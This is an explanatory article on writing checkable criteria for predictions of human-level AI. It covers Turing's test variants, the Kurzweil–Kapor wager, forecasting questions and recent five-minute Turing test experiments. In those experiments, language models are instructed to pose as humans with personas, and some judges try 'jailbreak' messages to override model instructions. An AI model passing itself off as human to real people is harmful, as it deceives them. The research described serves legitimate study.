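# How to specify a checkable date for human-level AI: repeated, unrestricted Turing tests with expert judges

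## What a checkable prediction of human-level AI has to state

People often predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human level by a certain year, such as 2029. They usually mean a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, which many of them call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Neither "human-level AI" nor "AGI" has a settled definition, and sometimes large sums depend on one. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) cites a dispute between Microsoft and the AI company OpenAI over what "artificial general intelligence" means in a $13 billion contract.

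Suppose two people write down a prediction of human-level AI by 2030 and meet that year to settle it. By then, an AI system can draft a contract, prove a theorem and talk sensibly for an hour, but it loses the thread of any project that lasts more than a week. One of them says the prediction came true, because the system beats most people at most of the things they have tried it on. The other says it failed, because no employer could give the system a job and leave it unsupervised. Both are honest, and they may agree on every fact about what the system can do, but they disagree about what "AI" and "human level" meant. They can't settle the disagreement because neither of them wrote down what the terms meant when they made the prediction.

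Forecasters call the written conditions that determine whether a prediction came true "resolution criteria". For human-level AI, these criteria have to specify seven things.

1. Which system counts. A public product, a laboratory prototype and a bundle of specialised programs behind one chat window are different candidates. So is a program with a person quietly helping it.
2. What task it has to do. This could be a conversation, an examination or a month of paid work. "Human level" names no task at all.
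3. With whom the comparison is made. An average adult, a competent professional and the best person in the field set very different standards.
4. How reliably the system must succeed. A machine that manages the task once in a hundred attempts "can do it", and so can one that manages it ninety-nine times.
5. What evidence settles the matter. A company's own demonstration is weaker than a set of trials that outsiders ran and recorded.
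6. Who rules on the result. This person or body is the arbiter, and the choice matters most when something happens that the criteria did not foresee.
7. By what date, and with what result if nobody holds a test. Without the last clause, one side will say in 2030 that no machine passed and the other will say that nobody gave a machine the chance.

The best-known attempts to fill in this list use some form of the Turing test. They include a $20,000 wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and several questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who devised the test, specified only part of it.

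### The game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought it absurd to answer the question from the ordinary meaning of its words, because that would amount to taking an opinion poll.

The game begins with three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), whom later writers often call the judge. The judge sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The judge asks them questions, and they answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to mislead the judge, and may describe a woman's haircut when asked about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the judge, and probably does best by telling the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can write the same thing. At the end, the judge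 has to say which of X and Y is the woman.

Then a machine takes over the man's part. Turing asked whether the judge would now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. Some scholars think this means the machine has to pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, thinks that unlikely, since Turing later gives B's part to a man. On the usual reading, B is a human foil of either sex, and the judge in this three-party test has to work out which of the two partners is the machine.

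The Turing test specifies several of the seven items on the list. The task is typed conversation on almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. The imagined player declines the sonnet and, after about thirty seconds, gives the sum as 105621 instead of 105721. As Copeland reads the test, a machine, too, may pause and give a plausible wrong answer if that makes it look more human. Players may also boast, because the judge cannot demand a practical demonstration.

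Turing also specified which systems count. He wanted to allow any engineering technique, including methods whose products the engineers could not explain, but to exclude human beings "born in the usual manner". Allowing any technique, however, would admit a person whom biologists had grown from a single cell, a feat he would have admired but not called building a thinking machine. He therefore allowed only digital computers.

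Proudfoot (2024), in the encyclopedia article *The Turing Test*, observes that Turing set no length for the game and did not say it needed one, so the judge might go on until he or she felt sure. Turing also gave no number of games, although he imagined several interrogators and statistics on how often they were right.

It is also unclear how to score the result. Some accounts require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human. Others keep Turing's comparison with the man-and-woman game. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, says the machine does well if it fools the judge at least as often as the man does. The pass mark then depends on how well the men act. It would be 40 games out of 100 if the men fool the judge that often, but only 10 if they are poor actors and manage only 10. Scoring the test this way also requires running the man-and-woman games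 with the same care. A third group takes its pass mark from a forecast Turing made later in his paper.

### The jury of 1952

Turing described a different arrangement in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a radio discussion that the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January of that year. The other speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator, and its members question one hidden partner at a time. In such a two-party test, the judge must say whether the partner is a person or a machine without anyone to compare it with.

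The jury makes many judgments, and sometimes the partner is a person. Proudfoot explains that Turing included human partners because jurors who dread the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine could otherwise answer "machine" every time. The machine may use tricks such as waiting before it replies or misspelling a word. To pass, it has to fool a considerable proportion of the jury, whose members should not be experts on machines.

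"A considerable proportion" is no easier to apply than "as often". The change from two partners to one also matters. Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* that machines do worse in three-party tests, most likely because the judge can compare the two conversations. A prediction that mentions only "the Turing test" therefore leaves open whether the machine must pass an easier test or a harder one.

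### A forecast that became a pass rule

In the 1950 paper, Turing said he expected that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

This sentence became famous because it contains a date, a kind of machine, a kind of judge, a time limit and a percentage, which is more than most predictions about AI contain even now. It still doesn't meet every requirement on the list, since Turing named no arbiter and no number of games, and "about fifty years" leaves the deadline uncertain by several years. The larger problem was that people mistook the numbers in his prediction for the rules of the test.

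There are good reasons to read the figures in Turing's prediction only as a forecast. Turing introduced the prediction as a statement of his own beliefs and went on to defend the use of conjecture in science. He had already set the standard for the machine, the comparison with the man and the woman, at the start of the paper. The 70% figure is also an odd threshold for a test of whether a judge can tell two players apart, since a judge who could see no difference would be right half the time, and one who is right 70% of the time can still often tell them apart. A Harvard blog post, *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), concludes that Turing was predicting success at something much easier than his own test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters of the test, which have fixed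 values only in one prediction about it. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* treats the prediction as a throwaway remark.

In the 1952 radio discussion, Newman supposed that a machine would need a long time before it stood a chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered that it would need at least a hundred years. If five minutes and 70% had been his standard for passing, he would have expected a pass around 2000 in the 1950 paper and no earlier than 2052 in the radio discussion. He may have changed his mind in those two years, but it seems likelier that he was talking about two tasks of different difficulty.

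Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who have organised many Turing tests, disagree. They grant that Turing's sentence looks more like a prediction, but they point out that he gave figures for his game nowhere else. They read the sentence as a rule that a machine passes if judges fail to identify it in at least 30% of five-minute conversations. This is a weak reading of Turing, but it has some practical merit because every test needs a time limit and a pass mark. Organisers may use these numbers if they present them as their own choice and not as Turing's.

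In June 2014, the University of Reading organised a competition at the Royal Society in London. Its *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test "for the very first time". Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that the program convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute online chats that it was a real person.

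The program convinced ten of thirty judges, or 33%. If it had convinced nine, the figure would have been exactly 30%, and whether it passed would have depended on the wording of the rule. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gives the rule as "more than 30%", while Warwick and Shah's paper uses both "more than 30%" and "30% or more". If passing had required that judges do no better than chance, the program would have clearly failed, since about two in three identified it correctly. It was also not the first program to exceed 30%, since PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same entry adds that all these trials were too small to show how an average judge would do.

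The test conditions also helped the program. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* reports that one of the judges, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, said the five minutes covered two conversations at once and the system often lagged, so a judge might get only four or five exchanges with each partner. The organisers counted an "unsure" verdict on the machine as a failure to identify it. The program posed as a foreign child, which gave it an excuse for odd English and for not knowing things.

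Some critics chatted with the program online and published the poor results as evidence against it. Warwick and Shah reasonably object that these critics knew in advance that they were talking to a machine, whereas the judges did not. They also publish a conversation in which the program fooled a judge who was an expert on robotics. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the judges must have been fools, but it doesn't justify the 30% pass mark.

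Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, said that the test had not been passed because machines were still very far from human-level AI. Warwick and Shah agreed that Eugene Goostman had no human-like intelligence, but in their view passing the test never implied any. The two sides disagreed about what "passed" meant, much like the two people who meet in 2030.

### Rigour and feasibility

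A good specification is rigorous and feasible. It is rigorous if a pass is hard to get by luck, trickery or a lenient reading of the rules. The 2014 event was open to all three because it had thirty judges, a teenage persona and a borrowed pass mark. A specification is feasible if somebody will run the test and the people concerned will accept the result.

More rigorous tests are generally less feasible, because the safeguards take time, money and willing participants. Temtsin and colleagues wanted to follow Turing's 1950 instructions closely, with no time limit and with the man-and-woman game as the standard of comparison. A game with the computer takes two people and a game with the man and the woman takes three, so 42 games of each kind needed 210 participants. They then lost ten of the 84 games to server faults and to participants who misunderstood their roles. The results of such careful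 work can easily come out after the system it examines has been replaced. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, and the August 2026 version of their paper already discusses other researchers' tests of GPT-5.

The online game "Human or Not?" is at the other extreme. According to the same paper, about 1.5 million people played it and held more than ten million conversations. Each conversation lasted two minutes, and experimenters can't see whether an online player is distracted. A sample that large nearly removes luck from the result, but two minutes of casual chat is still not a thorough test.

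Organisers may choose an easier test because the available machines are too weak for a harder one. Warwick and Shah kept their tests to five minutes partly because they judged the chatbots of the time unready for anything longer. This is understandable in a competition, where entrants need some chance of success. In a dated prediction, though, it would make the standard for human-level AI depend on what machines could do at the time.

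A test still needs some safeguards, because people have to accept the verdict. The 2014 competition was practical enough to hold, but experts were disputing its result within days. Once a test is rigorous enough for people to believe a pass, each further requirement (more judges, longer sessions, a second set of games for comparison) makes it more likely that no test takes place before the deadline and the default result decides the question. If the default is "no", a sceptic who helps to write the rules gains from every extra requirement, including those that do little to make a pass more convincing.

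## The wording of the existing wagers and forecasting questions

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) words the wager between Ray Kurzweil and the sceptic Mitch Kapor as Kapor's prediction that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. Kapor wins by default if none has passed by then, for whatever reason. The stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if he is right, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

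Under the rules published in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, so "by 2029" includes that whole year. The rules also fix many details that Turing left open, including the length of the conversations and the number of judges. These rules are general, and a committee will write detailed ones for each test, covering the equipment, the procedure, the instructions to participants and the checks on the integrity of the result. The committee's main job is to prevent cheating, and where the general rules give no answer, it must follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can.

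The rules don't specify which subjects the judges may raise. Kapor promised "no restriction on the subject matter", but only in the essay he wrote in support of his side. Kurzweil assumed the same in his essay, where he expected judges to ask about basic knowledge, current events and the candidate's personal history. Because both men took this for granted, as Turing had, a committee would probably allow every subject, but one sentence in the rules would have removed the doubt.

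### Who may take part in the wager

The rules define a "Human" as a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, either internally (a neural implant) or externally (a computer). The person also may not be genetically enhanced beyond the human level of 2001. A "Computer" is any nonbiological intelligence. It may imitate neurons in software, but it may not contain living neurons or a person.

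The rules prevent hidden human help by banning people from the machine's side, and they define a human in a way that stops judges and foils from borrowing a machine's abilities. That definition may be too strict. By 2029 nearly anyone fit to serve as a judge will have worked with AI systems for years, and a literal reader could say that an external computer has enhanced that person's intelligence. The sensible reading is that nobody may use such help during the test, but the rules don't limit the condition to the test, and they also apply it to committee members.

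The committee picks three judges and three foils "using its best judgment". The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. The rules set no other condition on the foils and none on the judges' skill, so the best-known wager on a demanding Turing test does not require expert judges, though Kapor's representative on the committee would presumably press for them.

Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews. The computer and the foils all try to seem as human as possible and may invent a past. The format combines Turing's two versions of the test, since a judge talks to one partner at a time, as in the 1952 jury version, but has four partners to compare before voting.

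### How a computer would win

After the interviews, the judges score the computer on two tests, and it has to pass both. In the Human Determination Test, each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and the computer passes if at least two of the three judges label it human. In the Rank Order Test, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer passes if its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two foils.

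The ranking guards against generous judges. Suppose all three judges label everyone human because they are unsure, but each ranks the computer least human. The computer then passes the Human Determination Test unanimously but fails the Rank Order Test, because its median rank is 1 and every foil's is higher.

Yet a computer can pass the Rank Order Test without seeming more human than most people. Suppose the three judges rank it 3, 2 and 1, where 4 is the most human. One foil gets 4 from every judge, another gets 2, 1 and 3, and the last gets 1, 3 and 2. The computer's median rank is 2, the same as that of two foils, so it passes even though no judge put it first and one put it last.

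The committee writes the judges' instructions, and the rules don't specify whether to tell judges that exactly one of the four candidates is a computer. A judge who knows this will probably label one candidate a machine and three human, while one who doesn't may name two machines or none. The number of machines judges expect could therefore decide a close result.

A more serious omission is that the rules don't specify how to combine trial results into a session result. They require at least three trials per session but define a pass only for the votes that follow one set of interviews. The computer might need to pass one trial, two out of three, or all of them. Kurzweil could argue that one is enough, because he wins if a computer passes "as described above", and the description covers one trial. Kapor could answer that nobody would require at least three trials if one lucky result were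 enough.

Kurzweil, a committee member or the Long Now Foundation can also call a session before the final one in 2029 and choose the computer for it. Kurzweil and the committee members have to raise the money for any early session they call. The foundation may refuse to hold more than two early sessions if they become too much of a burden. With two early sessions and the final one, computers would get at least nine trials, and on the lenient reading Kapor would have to win all of them. The rules also don't specify whether the same judges and foils return for later trials. If they do, the judges will have hours of earlier conversation for comparison, and the later trials will not be independent of the first.

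### Changing the wager's rules

Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on the committee or name someone in their place, and these two members choose a third to represent the middle ground. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member. If either man is unavailable, the Foundation fills his seat with someone who represents the views in his essay. The committee sets its own procedure for breaking deadlocks.

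The two men can change the general rules by agreement, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. They need one of four grounds:

- The rules contain an inconsistency.
- They conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine.
- They are unfair.
- They are infeasible.

The committee may not need this power to decide how to combine the trials' results, because that could be one of the details it has to supply anyway. It should decide before the first session, since after the votes each side will know which interpretation favors it.

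The infeasibility ground for changing the rules is a reasonable answer to the risk that a demanding test never takes place. If nobody can recruit people for 72 hours of interviews, the parties can shorten them, but this means a forecaster cannot be sure that the interviews of 2029 will last two hours. The ground concerning Turing's intent allows broader changes. If a computer failed only because it answered too quickly and knew too much, Kurzweil could argue that the rules no longer measured human-level intelligence. He would need Kapor's consent to change them, so this ground matters most if one of the two is no longer available. Kurzweil republished the rules unchanged in July 2020.

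### Two questions that add other tasks

On Metaculus, users submit probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast. Unlike a wager, a question has no two parties who can agree to amend it, so its wording has to cover more cases in advance.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened one of the site's two main questions on general AI. An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had no "weakly" in its title. Even then, its author conceded that the definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, on human-machine parity. In this older version, a single unified software system has to do four things:

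- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the system must work out from common sense what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

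The Turing test in this list refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that is no longer held. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the format of the 2018 final, in which four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The question adds the word "reliably" without defining it, so it could mean fooling half the judges in one contest or in several. A narrower Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, resolved as "ambiguous".

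The SAT condition is hard to check. The training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct. Developers train large language models on a great deal of internet text, which probably contains many more exams. A model could therefore solve every problem and still break the condition, and only its developer would be able to tell. The required 75th-percentile score also fits badly with the question's standard that all four tasks should be easy for "a typical college-educated human", because three in four students score below it.

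The word "unified" excludes a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays the game. The author added that this was not an extra test of introspection. The clause defines which system counts, the first item on the list of seven, better than most specifications do. A chatbot that hands the game to a separate program is still hard to classify, because it could report fluently on the other program's play.

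The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, or through a "confident credible statement by its developers" that the system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Accepting the developers' statement makes the question easier to resolve, but also easier to resolve wrongly, since a company profits from such an announcement. *Forecasting AGI*, a forum post comparing forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, raises this worry about a market on OpenAI, because the company might announce AGI as a marketing strategy. A correctly priced market would then overstate the chance of actual AGI.

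The companion question, on the "first general AI system", replaces all four tasks with harder ones. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records the criteria as of February 2026. The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. It is adversarial, meaning that the organisers tell the judges to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine. The system must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary written instructions, and average at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset that spans many fields. There is also a programming test.

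This wording, too, requires the system to pass the Turing test "reliably", but it then accepts a single demonstration if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. They may also accept a test that is "sufficiently similar". The looser rule presumably applies, so one successful test would be enough. The criteria don't specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the machine must fool, and they don't require the judges to be experts. A two-hour test of this kind sounds harder than the Loebner contest, but its difficulty depends on what the administrators consider good design.

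The comparison with people has also changed. Each task need only be completable "by at least some humans", and these can be different people for different tasks, so one person may build the car and another answer the questions on law. The system must do everything itself, which few individuals could. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria and, like the weaker question, can be resolved by a demonstration, a statement by the developers or a committee vote.

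### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written several forecasting questions on AI, dropped the additional tasks and specified the conversation more closely. His Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, opened on 19 July 2022. He presented it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than one he had used before.

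Barnett defines a Turing test broadly. Somebody instructs an AI system to pretend to be a human participant and instructs the judges to tell it from the human foils. The format is free, and the participants may use any media as long as they can communicate in natural language. Three adjectives then narrow the field:

- **Long:** the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed:** every judge and every foil has an expert's understanding of contemporary AI and of the ways in which it fails.
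- **Adversarial:** the judges try in good faith, and as well as they can, to unmask the AI, and the foils try equally hard to show that they are human.

Judges and foils should understand that they share the goal of making the AI lose. This closes a loophole in Kurzweil's wager, where the foils must respond in as human a way as possible but may make up their histories and have no duty to help the judges. Barnett's foils know how language models fail and can steer the conversation towards those failures.

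A series of short conversations can satisfy the definition of a "long" test. If twelve judges each spent ten minutes with the AI, one straight after another, it would be talking for two consecutive hours. The administrators would probably reject such a test as badly designed, but the definition permits it. The wager rules it out by requiring each judge to spend two hours with each candidate.

The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the foils. The judges need not give numerical ratings. In Barnett's example, there are five foils, and the AI passes if at least half of the judges name a foil as their single best guess for the impostor. Each of those judges has rated the AI above one foil in five, which is exactly 20%. With six foils, at least half of the judges would have to rate the AI above two of them, and with one foil, above the only one. The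 difficulty therefore changes with the number of foils, which Barnett left open along with the number of judges and the number of trials.

The question resolves on the date someone publishes a credible document reporting a pass. Metaculus's administrators judge whether the test met the criteria, and they try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who broke the rules. Of the three Metaculus questions, this is the strictest about who takes part and about evidence, since a developer's word that its system could pass is not enough. It also depends the most on someone being willing to assemble a group of AI experts and pay them. No organisation is obliged to do so, whereas the wager provides for a final session in 2029.

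### A market without criteria of its own

On Manifold, people trade on outcomes, mostly with play money. Its market *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". Manifold's headline AGI forecast, the large clock on its AI page, is based on this market.

For "proposed testing criteria", the market's description refers traders to Barnett's question or the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, which are different tests. A conversation with three intelligent judges who know little about AI could satisfy the wager but not Barnett's question. A machine that half of Barnett's judges place above one foil in five could pass his test but fail the wager's ranking. The description also calls the criteria a draft that may change to fit the spirit of the question. This lets the market adopt a good test once somebody holds one, but until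 then, traders who disagree about the spirit are betting on different things.

The word "capable" is another difficulty because it allows the market to resolve to a year in which nobody ran a test. One trader asked when the tests would take place and how anyone could know that existing systems wouldn't already pass. Another replied that probably none were planned, and guessed that the most likely resolution was for one side to concede the 2002 wager without a test.

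### The specifications side by side

The table compares the five specifications on the seven things a checkable prediction has to state. "Weakly general AI" refers to the older wording.

| What the prediction must state | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Barnett's question | Manifold's "high quality" market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Any nonbiological intelligence, without people or living neurons inside | One unified software system | One unified software system | Any AI system | Any AI system |
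| 2. Task | Two-hour text interview with each judge | Loebner-type conversation, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics, an Atari game | Two-hour conversation with text, images and audio; model car; questions from many fields; programming | Conversation over at least two consecutive hours, in any medium that allows language | An adversarial Turing test, with details from the wager or from Barnett |
| 3. Comparison | Three foils unknown to the judges | A typical college-educated person | At least some humans | Foils who are experts on AI | Human foils of unstated skill |
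| 4. Reliability | In a trial, two of three judges fooled and a median rank no lower than two foils'; no rule for combining trials | "Reliably" in conversation; fixed marks for the other tasks | One demonstration of the conversation and of the car assembly; fixed marks for the rest | Half the judges rate the AI above a fifth of the foils; number of trials open | Not stated |
| 5. Evidence | An official session | A demonstration or the developers' statement | A demonstration or the developers' statement | A credible published document about an actual test | Not stated |
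| 6. Arbiter | Three-member committee, under the Long Now Foundation | The question's author and two experts of his choice, if people disagree | Metaculus's administrators for the design of the Turing test; a committee vote if people disagree | Metaculus's administrators | Not stated |
| 7. Date and default | End of 2029; without a pass, Kapor wins | Date of the first public description; open until 2200 | Date of the first public announcement; no deadline | Date of the published document; open until 2100 | Year in which a capable system exists; the last option covers all later years |

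The last row matters when comparing the forecasts, because their dates refer to different events. Suppose a company builds a system in March 2028 that could pass any of these tests, and describes it publicly in March 2029. A university tests it that September, with AI experts as judges, and publishes a report in February 2030 that it passed convincingly. The Manifold market should resolve to 2028. The question on weakly general AI should resolve to March 2029 if its arbiters accept that the system met the criteria. Barnett's question should resolve to February 2030. Kurzweil would lose his bet unless the system had also passed in one of the wager's own sessions before the end of 2029.

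### What forecasters expect

In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The middle half of the probability ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The range can start in the past because the question resolves to the date when someone first described the system in public, so forecasters can believe that a qualifying system already exists but the arbiters have yet to recognise it.

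A year earlier, at the end of October 2025, the median on Anthony's question was 17 October 2027. It moved by only six weeks over the following year, despite rapid progress. This may be because no one has held the required test, rather than because AI systems lack the ability to pass it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argued in 2023 that the conversation was the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which an opponent looks for the system's weak points. It is also the only one that needs an organiser, judges and foils.

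The forecast for the first general AI system moved much further. It was April 2033 in the copy Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. By October, the Metaculus forecast was 8 November 2030, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, programming or the two-hour conversation. They may also be answering the question in the title, when general AI will arrive, and paying little attention to the model car requirement. The combined forecast does not show which explanation is right.

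The latest figures for the other two tests are about a year older. At the end of October 2025, 175 forecasters predicted that an AI would pass Barnett's test on 10 May 2029, with a range from 9 November 2026 to October 2033. Barnett's 2020 question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asks about the Kurzweil–Kapor wager itself. On 9 November 2025, Metaculus showed an 85% chance of a pass, based on 525 forecasters.

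These two forecasts are consistent only if the wager's test is considerably easier to pass or more likely to take place. A median in May 2029 and an upper quartile in October 2033 imply a 50% to 75% chance, probably nearer 50%, that an AI passes Barnett's test before 2030. The same site gave the wager 85%. Barnett's requirement of expert judges and foils may explain some of the gap, and the wager's scheduled 2029 session may explain some more. The gap may also partly reflect differences between the two groups of forecasters.

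Traders on Manifold were less confident about the wager. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. That market resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, and no other Turing test counts. Traders therefore have to consider the chance that the session never takes place or goes wrong, as well as the chance that the machine fails.

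The market on a "high quality" test is the hardest to interpret. Its expected year was 2032 in December 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 on 9 May 2026. These figures are probability-weighted averages, which can be far from the median. When the average was 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The scale also stops at about 2050, and traders treat its last option as "this year or any later one". An average of 2046 on this scale requires at least 60% of the probability to be after 2040. Traders are unlikely to have learned enough about AI in five months to justify a delay of fourteen years. Thin trading, or doubts about how a market with draft criteria will resolve, would explain the jump better.

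## Conversation length and the experiments run so far

The Kurzweil–Kapor wager and Barnett's question both call for two hours of conversation. The experiments behind recent headlines about machines passing the Turing test used much shorter conversations, usually five minutes. Forecasters can use those results only if they know how a machine's chances of passing change when the judge has more time.

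### What more time could reveal

A longer conversation gives the judge more chances to catch a mistake and allows questions that don't fit into a short one. A judge can ask about a partner's job at the start and come back to it an hour later, or explain the rules of an invented game and then play it. A machine may write good individual replies but still contradict itself over a hundred of them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much conversation length could matter. Suppose a machine gives itself away in one reply out of 200, the judge always notices, and a judge who has noticed nothing guesses at random. The judge will be right 51% of the time after four replies, about as many as a machine gives in a typical five-minute game, and 53% of the time after 11 replies, which is typical of a 15-minute game. At the same pace, a two-hour conversation contains 88 replies, and the judge will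 be right 68% of the time.

The machine is equally good in all three cases, but only the longest conversation exposes it in a reasonable amount of judging time. To have an 80% chance of telling the judges' accuracy from guesswork at the usual level of statistical significance, organisers would need about 2,700 of the 15-minute games (675 hours of judging) or about 60 of the two-hour games (120 hours). So a longer conversation can reduce the total judging time if mistakes build up in this way.

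Longer conversations may not help judges. If a machine gives itself away in the first few replies or never, extra time adds nothing, and a tired judge may do worse. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read online group discussions and tried to pick out the human ones. They did better with moderately long threads than with very short ones, but at 16 posts their accuracy fell to nearly chance, perhaps because they lost focus. Those readers couldn't ask questions, though, so a judge who controls the conversation may stay alert for longer.

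### The five-minute games

The main evidence on short conversations comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, released their first results in March 2025 and published them in PNAS in May 2026, together with a longer replication. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. These 284 participants played 1,023 games that counted. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human foil.

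The judge saw two chat windows side by side and knew that one partner was a person and the other a machine. The judge wrote first in both windows, and messages were limited to 300 characters. After five minutes, or earlier if ready, the judge decided which partner was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so the judge typically sent each partner about four.

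The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. The first told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and included the rules of the game and some recent news. The second set added a persona prompt, which described the character the model should play: an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt and these two models after a preliminary comparison of five prompts and seven models.

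ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If judges can't tell a language model from a human, the model may be very good, or they may be guessing without reading. If they can still identify ELIZA as a machine, they are paying at least some attention.

The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

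| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
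| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. With the persona prompt, both models passed in both groups, and judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. Without the persona, both models passed among the Prolific participants, but neither passed among the students.

The judges identified ELIZA correctly most of the time, so they were not guessing blindly, but in nearly one in four verdicts they chose a rule-based program from the 1960s over a person. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) takes this as a sign that something was wrong with the setting, noting that participants received no bonus for a correct answer and had to learn the instructions for both roles at once. Jones and Bergen found that many of those who chose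 ELIZA did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One judge thought that an AI would not be so rude. These judges had thought about the evidence but had the wrong idea of what a machine is like, and a longer conversation would not necessarily have corrected it.

### What the judges asked

Few judges used their limited questions to test the machine's intellect. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the partner's day, job or other personal details, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They asked directly whether the partner was human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning, as in Turing's own examples, in only 12%.

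Judges did best when they wrote something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. These tactics were rare, and the judges who thought of them may have been better judges anyway, so the figures don't prove that the tactics work. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because language models were trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love or standing in the wind.

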